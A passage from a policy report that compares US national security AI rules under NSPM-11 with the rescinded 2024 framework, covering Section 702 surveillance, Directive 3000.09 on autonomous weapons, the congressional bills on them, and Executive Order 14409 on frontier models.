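| No unlawful suppression of speech or of the right to a lawyer | Ban on censoring free speech | Kept for speech, weakened for lawyers |
| No unlawful discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits | Duty to respect the Constitution | Weakened |
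| No inferring of emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None | Dropped |
| No inferring of religion, politics, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometrics alone | None | Dropped |
| No estimates of civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General testing requirement; commanders' responsibility | Weakened |
| No final immigration decisions by AI | None | Dropped |
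| No intelligence reports based only on AI without a warning to readers | None | Dropped |
| No removal of the human from decisions on nuclear weapons | None | Dropped |
| Risk and impact assessment before use | None | Dropped |
| Realistic testing before use | "Rigorous" testing, with no stated timing | Weakened |
| Independent review, where practicable | None | Dropped |
| Human oversight of decisions based on AI | Controllable systems; accountable commanders | Weakened |
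| Training for operators on the specific system | General training curriculum | Weakened |
| Waivers of the precautions for up to a year, with a public yearly count | Waivers only for keeping contracts with uncooperative companies | Dropped |
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, sent to the White House | None | Dropped |
| Yearly report by privacy officials, public where possible | Unspecified "reporting requirements" in the policy due in September | Weakened |

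Losing the 2024 bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination matters little, because they covered only conduct that was already "unlawful". NSPM-11's ban on censorship is not limited to unlawful conduct, so on paper it is slightly stronger. The more serious losses are the bans on practices that the law may allow, such as using a photograph of someone's face to guess their politics.

The framework also directed agencies not to use a high-impact system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if realistic testing failed to show that it worked as intended. NSPM-11 requires testing but sets no consequence for a bad result.

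In a 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, civil liberties groups asked the Biden administration to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, including biometric surveillance (Brennan Center, 2024). But the framework did not ban mass surveillance as such, and it put real-time biometric tracking in the high-impact group, where an agency could proceed after taking precautions.

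The precautions also have almost no track record. Agencies had 180 days to start following them, which put the deadline in late April 2025, three months after Trump took office. Nobody can show that the precautions prevented abuses or that they would have been too slow.

The missing policy could still restore many of these protections if it follows M-25-21, the memorandum for civilian agencies that Trump's OMB issued in April 2025. That memorandum kept a category of high-impact AI uses that require minimum precautions. For now, an agency that uses AI to help decide benefit claims has more specific public rules to follow than one that uses AI to look for spies.

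### What "unauthorized or unlawful" leaves open

NSPM-11 bans surveillance only if it is "unauthorized or unlawful". When surveillance breaks no law, the ban applies only if nobody with the power to authorise it has done so. An agency can often give that approval itself, so the ban adds very little protection where no law restricts surveillance.

The drafters needed some qualifier, because a ban on all surveillance would shut down foreign intelligence. But they could have banned a specific practice, such as building profiles of Americans in bulk without a court order. An auditor could check compliance with such a rule without first deciding what the law permits.

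As Nguyen points out, NSPM-11 also leaves open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. In practice, the agency's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful surveillance into law. That would help if Congress also defined the forbidden conduct or gave people a way to sue. Otherwise, the statute would mostly repeat existing law.

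Anthropic raised the same problem when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that where such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has "not yet caught up" with AI (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*).

EPIC separately objects to the phrase "American citizens", which NSPM-11 uses in referring to privacy law. Constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons, such as permanent residents. The phrase cannot remove those protections, since NSPM-11 also requires agencies to follow applicable law, but it could still mislead an official who relies on the memorandum to determine who is protected.

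### What agencies may do with Americans' data

Agencies can buy a great deal of information about Americans. Phone apps record where their users go, and some of those records end up with data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of a customer's past movements, but it did not rule on purchases. Ball writes that the government has long treated purchased data as exempt from the limits on how it uses data about its own citizens, an exemption that critics call the data broker loophole.

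Until recently, a shortage of analysts also limited what agencies could do with such data. Suppose an agency has a year of location records for a million phones, and an analyst needs one hour to study each phone. The job would take about 500 years of full-time work, so the agency would look only at people it already had reason to suspect. A language model could study all million phones. Ordinary software can already guess where someone lives from where their phone is at night, but a language model can also read other records about that person and write a profile. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

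The FBI and other agencies can also search for an American's messages, without a warrant, in communications collected while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, including those exchanged with people in the United States. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year but not each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official reports and advocacy documents by the anoni.net community, cites a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

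Ball explains that a search for an American's name, phone number or email address must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence and is subject to audit. The FBI reported making 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 5,518 searches in 2024, an increase that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described as slight.

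All these limits apply only when someone searches for a particular American. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, whom Ball interviewed, points out that a model could analyse the whole collection without anyone typing in an American's name. An official might ask it to find everyone who seems to be helping a foreign campaign group, and the list it returned could include Americans. The government could then argue that the limits did not apply because it had never searched for an American. The FBI's yearly count might also leave out such an analysis, in which case a low count would not show that few Americans had been affected.

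Goitein describes an argument the government could make. There is no public evidence that an agency has relied on it, and the FISA court could reject it. But the risk follows from how the rules work, and Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, similarly concludes that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans.

### An example: profiles from purchased location data

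Suppose an intelligence agency buys the records from those million phones, all in one American city. It wants a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and to flag people who may be working for a foreign government.

The 2024 framework would have required the agency to check the list of bans first. The project would have been forbidden if the agency meant to pick out people solely because they had attended a protest or a mosque, even though the purchase was legal. If attendance was one clue among several, the project would probably have been allowed because of the word "solely". The ban on inferring someone's religion would not have applied, because it covered only inferences from biometrics, and location records are not biometrics.

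The project would probably have counted as high-impact, since it labels people as possible security threats. The agency would then have had to write down the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the model could fail, and explain why AI suited the task better than other methods. It would also have had to document where the data came from, test the model in realistic conditions, get an independent review if practicable and train the people who used the results. The agency would have listed the project in the yearly inventory for the White House.

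The agency could have avoided the precautions by arguing that the profiles were only background material and not a principal basis for any decision. Its chief AI officer could also have waived some of them. The people in the database would not have learned about it, because the inventory went only to the White House and the framework required notice only for certain decisions about federal staff.

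Under NSPM-11, the ban on surveillance does not apply if the agency's lawyers find the purchase and the analysis lawful and a senior official approves. The agency must still test the model and keep it under control, but NSPM-11 does not require it to assess the effect on the people profiled, consider a less intrusive method or report the project to anyone. Instead, it directs the agency to remove "unnecessary barriers" to using AI. Targeting people for their religion could still violate the Constitution, but no AI-specific rule would require anyone to check for that before the project began.

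The model might well run on the same data under either set of rules. The main differences are that the 2024 framework would have blocked the version aimed at protesters or worshippers and would have left a written record of the other version.

### How well the reply holds up

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable". The administration can point out that the Constitution and statutes bind agencies regardless of what a memorandum contains, that agencies could waive the old precautions, and that commanders remain accountable for what their staff do.

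Rescinding the framework did not make any illegal surveillance legal. It also did not take away anyone's right to sue, because the framework contained the same disclaimer of enforceable rights as NSPM-11. Agencies must still follow older rules. Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, requires them to handle information about US persons under procedures that the attorney general approves.

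But existing law is weakest in cases like the location project, where no statute clearly forbids the purchase. The framework added protection there because it restricted some uses of AI that were otherwise legal. People also have trouble enforcing the rights they do have. In a June post on Techdirt, EFF noted that people whose messages the FBI reads under Section 702 are not told and have very few ways of finding out.

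The administration is also right that the precautions were easy to waive. The chief AI officer of the agency that wanted to use a system could waive a precaution by finding that it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That standard is flexible, and the officer could renew the waiver every year.

However, the framework let officials waive only the precautions, not the nine bans. Each waiver needed written reasons and consultation with civil liberties officers or similar officials, and the chief AI officer had to report it to the White House within three days. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year, so Congress could at least have seen whether exceptions were becoming routine. NSPM-11 contains no precautions of this kind, so agencies need no waivers.

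Accountability is the administration's weakest argument, because commanders can be held accountable only if there is a standard they have to meet. Once the framework's precautions took effect in April 2025, a commander who skipped the risk assessment without a waiver would have broken a written rule that an inspector general could cite. Under NSPM-11, a commander can approve the location project today and be in compliance as long as the lawyers consider it legal.

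Accountability through the chain of command also depends on who is in it. EFF objected in June when Trump named Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, a post that by law requires "extensive national security expertise". Horowitz warns that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

EPIC's main criticism therefore still holds despite the reply. NSPM-11 removed specific instructions and records that existing law does not replace, although it gave agencies no new legal powers over Americans.

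### Section 702 and the bills before Congress

NSPM-11 defers to the law on surveillance, so civil liberties protections depend heavily on what Congress does with that law. Section 702 has been in dispute all year. In April the House voted 235–191 to extend it for three years without requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' data, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill faced trouble in the Senate because it also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. Congress then settled for a 45-day extension. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden had first obtained a promise that the government would declassify a secret FISA court opinion.

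In June the House voted against another extension, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Collection did not stop, because the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets collection continue until the certification expires. The Brennan Center calculates that it will expire on March 17, 2027.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the NDAA. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that some senior Democrats, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also want to renew it before then. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that Congress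 would otherwise pass "a very different 702" early next year. Privacy advocates want to wait because they expect the same thing.

On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups opposed adding the renewal to the NDAA so late. They asked Congress to require a court order before agencies search for Americans' private communications, and to close the data broker loophole. Ball reports that by December 9, the White House and Republican leaders wanted to include the renewal in a large package that could combine the NDAA with government funding and a farm bill. Goitein warns that even a six-month renewal could allow about 18 months of collection, because each certification lasts a year.

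The government argues that Section 702 should be renewed because it is too valuable to lose. It has said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the law. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk. These are serious arguments for continuing the collection, but not against a warrant rule, because it would leave the collection of foreigners' messages untouched. At the 2025 rate, the rule would apply to about 20 FBI searches a day. Some of those are bound to be urgent, so a workable rule would need an exception for emergencies.

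Supporters can also argue that Congress has already reformed the law. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal, including putting the FBI's internal approval procedures into statute. CyberScoop found that supporters and critics disagreed about what the resulting numbers show.

A warrant rule for Section 702 would not cover the location project, because the agency bought those records rather than collecting them under FISA. Restricting such purchases would take a separate law. In April 2024 the House passed one, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. Advocates now want to attach a similar limit to the Section 702 renewal because, as Ball explains, congressional leaders rarely allow a vote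 on surveillance reform unless a surveillance power is about to expire.

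## The case for limits on lethal force in law

NSPM-11 defers to surveillance laws that Congress has fought over for decades, but there is much less law on lethal force for it to defer to. The law of war covers every strike, but the American rules specific to autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite at any time. A group of senators, mostly Democrats, wants Congress to put the main rules into statute. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, also supports legislation.

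### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the category of all tanks of a certain model would not count. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank potential targets, time its shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator controls the selection.

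Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both must pass a legal review and realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to defeat them. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

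Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, they verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. In the second, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

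Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones are also exempt, provided they fire at objects and not people. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would be exempt if a sailor watches and can stop it. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive puts no time limit on a waiver, though the testing and human judgment requirements still apply. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds one check by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and state its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration.

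### No weapon is off limits

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. A drone that hunts people without further human input is allowed if it passes the legal review and the review by senior officials.

The directive also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS this year that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". This misdescribes the 2023 text, which sets out how to approve weapons that need no operator after activation, but it could be accurate about practice. According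 to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the Pentagon could change its practice without revising the directive.

Some senators want Congress to make the senior review permanent by writing it into law, but there is almost no public record of how it works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. The Pentagon later refused to discuss any particular weapon's review with DefenseScoop (2023).

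The most common criticism, made by both Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. The right level does vary, since a sailor facing a missile has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a building to bomb next week has days. American allies use the same adjective. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy on "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's on "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But a standard this flexible is very hard to violate, because an investigator who thought an officer had exercised too little judgment would have no stated minimum to cite.

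### Why senators want a statute

As of December 9, there was no public report of the update due on September 3, so nobody outside the government can say what will change. NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomes the yearly review as a way to keep pace with the technology, and notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule. The reviews also give officials a yearly opportunity to weaken the rules without a vote in Congress.

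Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him. Gallego fears that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried about the revision itself because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he still wants a law that puts a human at the centre of decisions on the use of force. The two positions are compatible because commanders who want weapons that hit their targets may still not choose those targets carefully.

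The existing law on waivers applies to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by renaming the policy. But if a new version abolished the senior review, officials would have no review to waive and nothing to report. Only a statute that requires the review itself would prevent the Pentagon from abolishing it.

Supporters also cite public opinion. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that 75 percent of Americans in an ARI poll agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. The result shows little about which law people want, because ARI campaigns for such rules and few people would choose to leave these decisions "entirely" to AI.

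### What the bills would do

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S.4113) in March 2026. Her office's summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists three things the Pentagon could not use AI for: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, mass surveillance inside the United States, and lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The summary also calls for faster military adoption of AI. The effect of the weapons ban depends on what counts as involvement, since an officer who switches on a swarm of drones and assigns it an area to search is involved in some sense.

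The Senate Armed Services Committee went into more detail in its draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which it approved in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft repeats the directive's phrase about "appropriate" judgment but also requires that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses.

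NOTUS observed that the draft still does not describe what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair even with the added conditions, which specify the tools an operator must have but not how much time or information the operator must have.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, received much of the credit for the provision. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) calls it Kelly's amendment and reports that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by a vote of 18 to 9. The Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft along with large parts of a bill Kelly had co-written. Kelly then voted against the whole NDAA because of its cost and the war with Iran.

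O'Shaughnessy and Oyer also write that the amendment would effectively override the Pentagon's rewrite by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This overstates what codifying the directive would achieve, because the 2023 text already allows a weapon to select and engage targets with no further human input. A law based on that text would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review, but it would not put a person in charge of every strike.

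Some opponents of autonomous weapons may not want Congress to codify the directive. Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that the directive facilitates continued American development of these weapons. Codifying it would add Congress's approval, and the Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Rocco reports that the first draft of the House bill included AI training for the workforce, faster deployment of models and updates to policies on autonomous weapons, but nothing to strengthen human oversight of those weapons. Members could have amended the draft before the House passed the bill on July 22.

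The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and NSM-25's framework contained a similar rule until Trump rescinded it. A June 2 bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. Under the Senate draft, a model could draw up the list of targets for a nuclear strike, and the president would only have to approve or reject the strike.

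In the table, a dash means that published accounts report no provision on the subject.

| Proposal | Human control of force | Review and records | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, March | Bans lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement | – | Bans AI for launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand's bill, June | Covers autonomous weapons; some of Gillibrand's provisions entered the Senate draft | – | Bans AI for targeting |
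| Kelly's amendment, June | Requires "ultimate human responsibility" | Codifies the 2023 directive | – |
| Senate committee's NDAA, June | Requires "appropriate" judgment, supervision and a way to stop the system | Codifies the review; adds targeting records and an incident repository | Bans AI decisions to launch or detonate; allows AI targeting |
| House NDAA, first draft | No stronger oversight | Updates existing policies | – |

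### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defense authorization bill on December 8, based on its June bill and the one the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day but had not settled everything. The House copy, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. and has no bill number. As of December 9, there was no report that either chamber had passed the negotiated text.

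It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the Senate's rules on human judgment, its incident repository or its ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's announcement does not list the bill's contents. In its one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee promises faster work on autonomous systems and mentions no limits on them, but a one-page summary of such a long bill omits most of the provisions.

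The first two titles of the House copy, on procurement and research, confirm some measures that promote autonomy, including standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. No section heading in those titles refers to Directive 3000.09, human judgment or nuclear launch. This is weak evidence that the bill omits these subjects, because the two titles end at section 243, and Congress put last year's rule on waivers in section 1061.

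The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the negotiators' compromise sets no limits on the president's use of force in the war with Iran. They may have treated AI differently, since the Republican majority on the Senate committee had accepted the AI rules in June. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) had urged Congress in October to include robust AI rules.

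### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

Any statute would have to define what it limits, and experts disagree about the definitions. Those definitions were part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons.

*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, supports the directive's test of whether a system can select and engage targets by itself, but argues that the test should apply to the software that commands drones, as well as to the drone or missile people usually have in mind. That software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, and CSIS expects it to do so soon without an operator. CSIS therefore wants the definition to cover any "agent" that selects and engages targets, whether it is inside a munition or is the software directing one. Otherwise, CSIS argues, the testing and accountability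 rules will not apply where the lethal decision is made.

In the same paper, CSIS urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, so its proposal is not meant to slow the military down.

An article in Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter terms but not an overhaul, and gives an example of a gap. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a group in a known place and may not have approved an attack on a single tank parked beside a house.

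The directive's glossary explicitly rules out a target such as "any armored vehicle" by stating that a general class of targets is not a specific target group. The author's suggestion that the directive only hints at this limit is also less convincing. The glossary does not resolve the harder case of the scattered formation.

The two positions are closer than they appear. The Just Security article also calls for the update to cover AI agents that propose plans to commanders, and predicts that autonomy will move from single weapons into networks. The CSIS proposal would bring more software under the rules, which helps if the aim is to govern the decision to strike. But it would also extend the directive to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. CSIS's select-and-engage test is narrower and would make a better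 legal definition.

Neither approach can rely on a weapon's hardware. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Without that procedure, the same drone would be autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, so a useful law has to govern how the military uses weapons as well as which ones it buys.

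### An example: sixty targets in ten minutes

A model could read drone video, intercepted calls and intelligence files, and then rank sixty buildings and vehicles as possible targets. An officer with ten minutes to review the list would have ten seconds for each. If the officer approved fifty, missiles would hit them.

Under Directive 3000.09, the missiles are semi-autonomous because the officer selected every target. The definition expressly allows software to cue targets to an operator and rank them, so the missiles need no senior review. The model that produced the list might fall entirely outside the directive, which applies only to weapons. The directive's requirements for testing, readable controls and trained operators would then not apply to it.

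CSIS's definition would close part of this gap by bringing the model under the directive, so it would have to meet those requirements. As long as the officer approved each target, the model would probably still count as semi-autonomous and not need senior review. It would need that review if the Pentagon removed the officer or let the model fire at anything above a certain score.

Slotkin's ban would not stop the strikes either, because a human is involved. The Senate draft would require a record of why the model chose each target and a way to halt it. People could still disagree about whether ten seconds amounts to "appropriate" judgment.

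Someone with ten seconds to review a target may notice that it is in the wrong city, but can't find out whether the intelligence is ten years old. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe such an error early in the Iran war, when an American strike hit a school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who concluded that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had relied on outdated information. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blamed the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly.

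The military is under pressure to approve targets quickly. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked on the attacks at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a decision. But requiring human approval does little if the approvals have to keep up with the software. According to published accounts, none of the bills sets a minimum time for approval or requires the system to show an officer how old its evidence is. The Senate's targeting records would mostly help investigators after a mistake.

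### Speed, rivals and rigid statutes

Opponents of legal limits point out that some fighting, most clearly defence against a volley of missiles, is too fast for human decisions. That is a reason not to require a person to approve every shot, but the Senate draft contains no such requirement. It would codify the existing process, and the directive already exempts supervised defensive systems from senior review.

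Jamming is a harder problem. CSIS explains that most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and that many crash or drift off course when an enemy jams it. A drone that can finish its mission alone is most useful when nobody can supervise it. The Senate's supervision requirement could rule out such drones if it means a live link. Ukraine found a partial solution in June 2025, when it attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators chose the targets on their screens, and AI could guide the drones after they lost the signal. This works well against parked aircraft but less well against moving tanks.

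Rivals are the other main concern. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. CSIS warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". But CSIS says earlier in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence, which called the V2U autonomous, and reports that the drone can select and attack targets without an operator. Russia is clearly trying to build such weapons, but the evidence that it has succeeded is mixed.

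CSIS's evidence that Ukraine and Russia are ahead concerns software such as Ukraine's Delta, which coordinates drones from many sources, and it too has little to do with removing people from strikes. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by a single drone still takes three to six people. It attributes America's lag mainly to fragmented programmes that each build their own version. A law on human judgment would not have caused this fragmentation, so repealing one would not fix it.

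China may accept some limits. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" could describe the officer with ten seconds per target, and neither country has announced a way to check the other's compliance. Congress could not safely assume that China will comply, but opponents of a statute also cannot assume that it would reject every limit.

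Rounds also objected that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. This is a good reason to leave technical standards to the Pentagon, but a weaker reason to leave everything to it. The directive's basic test for autonomy dates from 2012, and CSIS still wants to build on it. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, so it can correct a rule that turns out badly.

A law could, however, make officials too cautious. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders mistook the original directive's review for a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons. Officials might be even more cautious about a statute. Congress could reduce that risk by copying the directive's exemptions into the law, so that programme managers could see which weapons need no review.

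The nuclear launch ban and the senior review are the easiest to defend against all these objections. The nuclear ban would not limit a commander in a drone war, and the review is already policy and allows waivers in an emergency. A broad ban on lethal autonomy is harder to justify while lawmakers cannot say what counts as human involvement.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. The headquarters that Hegseth announced on September 30 would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each service will set up its own component. The plan has grown quickly since April, when Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command,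 which would sit beneath an existing one. CSIS reports a request of about $54 billion for fiscal 2027 for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which was set up in late 2025 with $225 million.

Congress seems to agree more easily on organisation than on rules. The Senate committee's June draft would have required a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for training, doctrine and operations.

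Under the 2023 directive, the head of a combatant command must use each weapon in line with its testing and approval, and must get new approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. The new commander would have the same duties, but also a strong interest in getting more autonomous weapons into service. The senior review would check that interest, but the Pentagon can remove the review by rewriting the directive.

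If the negotiators dropped the Senate's rules from this year's NDAA, the next regular chance to pass them would be the fiscal 2028 bill. This year's negotiated text appeared more than two months after the fiscal year began. On a similar schedule, a command that met its October 2027 target would be running before Congress voted on limits for its weapons.

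## The case for binding rules on frontier models

A statute on autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon, but not a company that sells a dangerous model to the public. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several members of Congress and some AI safety researchers think the largest gap in American policy concerns the models themselves, whoever uses them. The main federal policy on such models, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary for companies.

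### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The order's section on frontier models begins by directing the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" by August 1. The tasks are secret, but such a benchmark might give a model hundreds of real programs and count the exploitable flaws it finds.

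The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Either way, an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial AI. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considers this a significant choice, since a civilian standards body could have had the job.

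A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing will be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, so a likely partner would be a bank or power company that wants to find security flaws in its systems before attackers get a similar model.

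The 30 days end at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on May 1 and to everyone else on June 1, the government could start testing on April 1. But 30 days is a maximum, so the company could offer three days. The order also sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Several companies' models may find the same flaw in a widely used program, and attackers can exploit the flaw if news of it spreads before a fix does. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which to fix first. It was due by July 2. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House launched it in mid-July. The Congressional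 Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it, and that a federal store of model details and threat data could itself attract attackers.

The final clause of the section on frontier models states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

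### The cancelled signing in May

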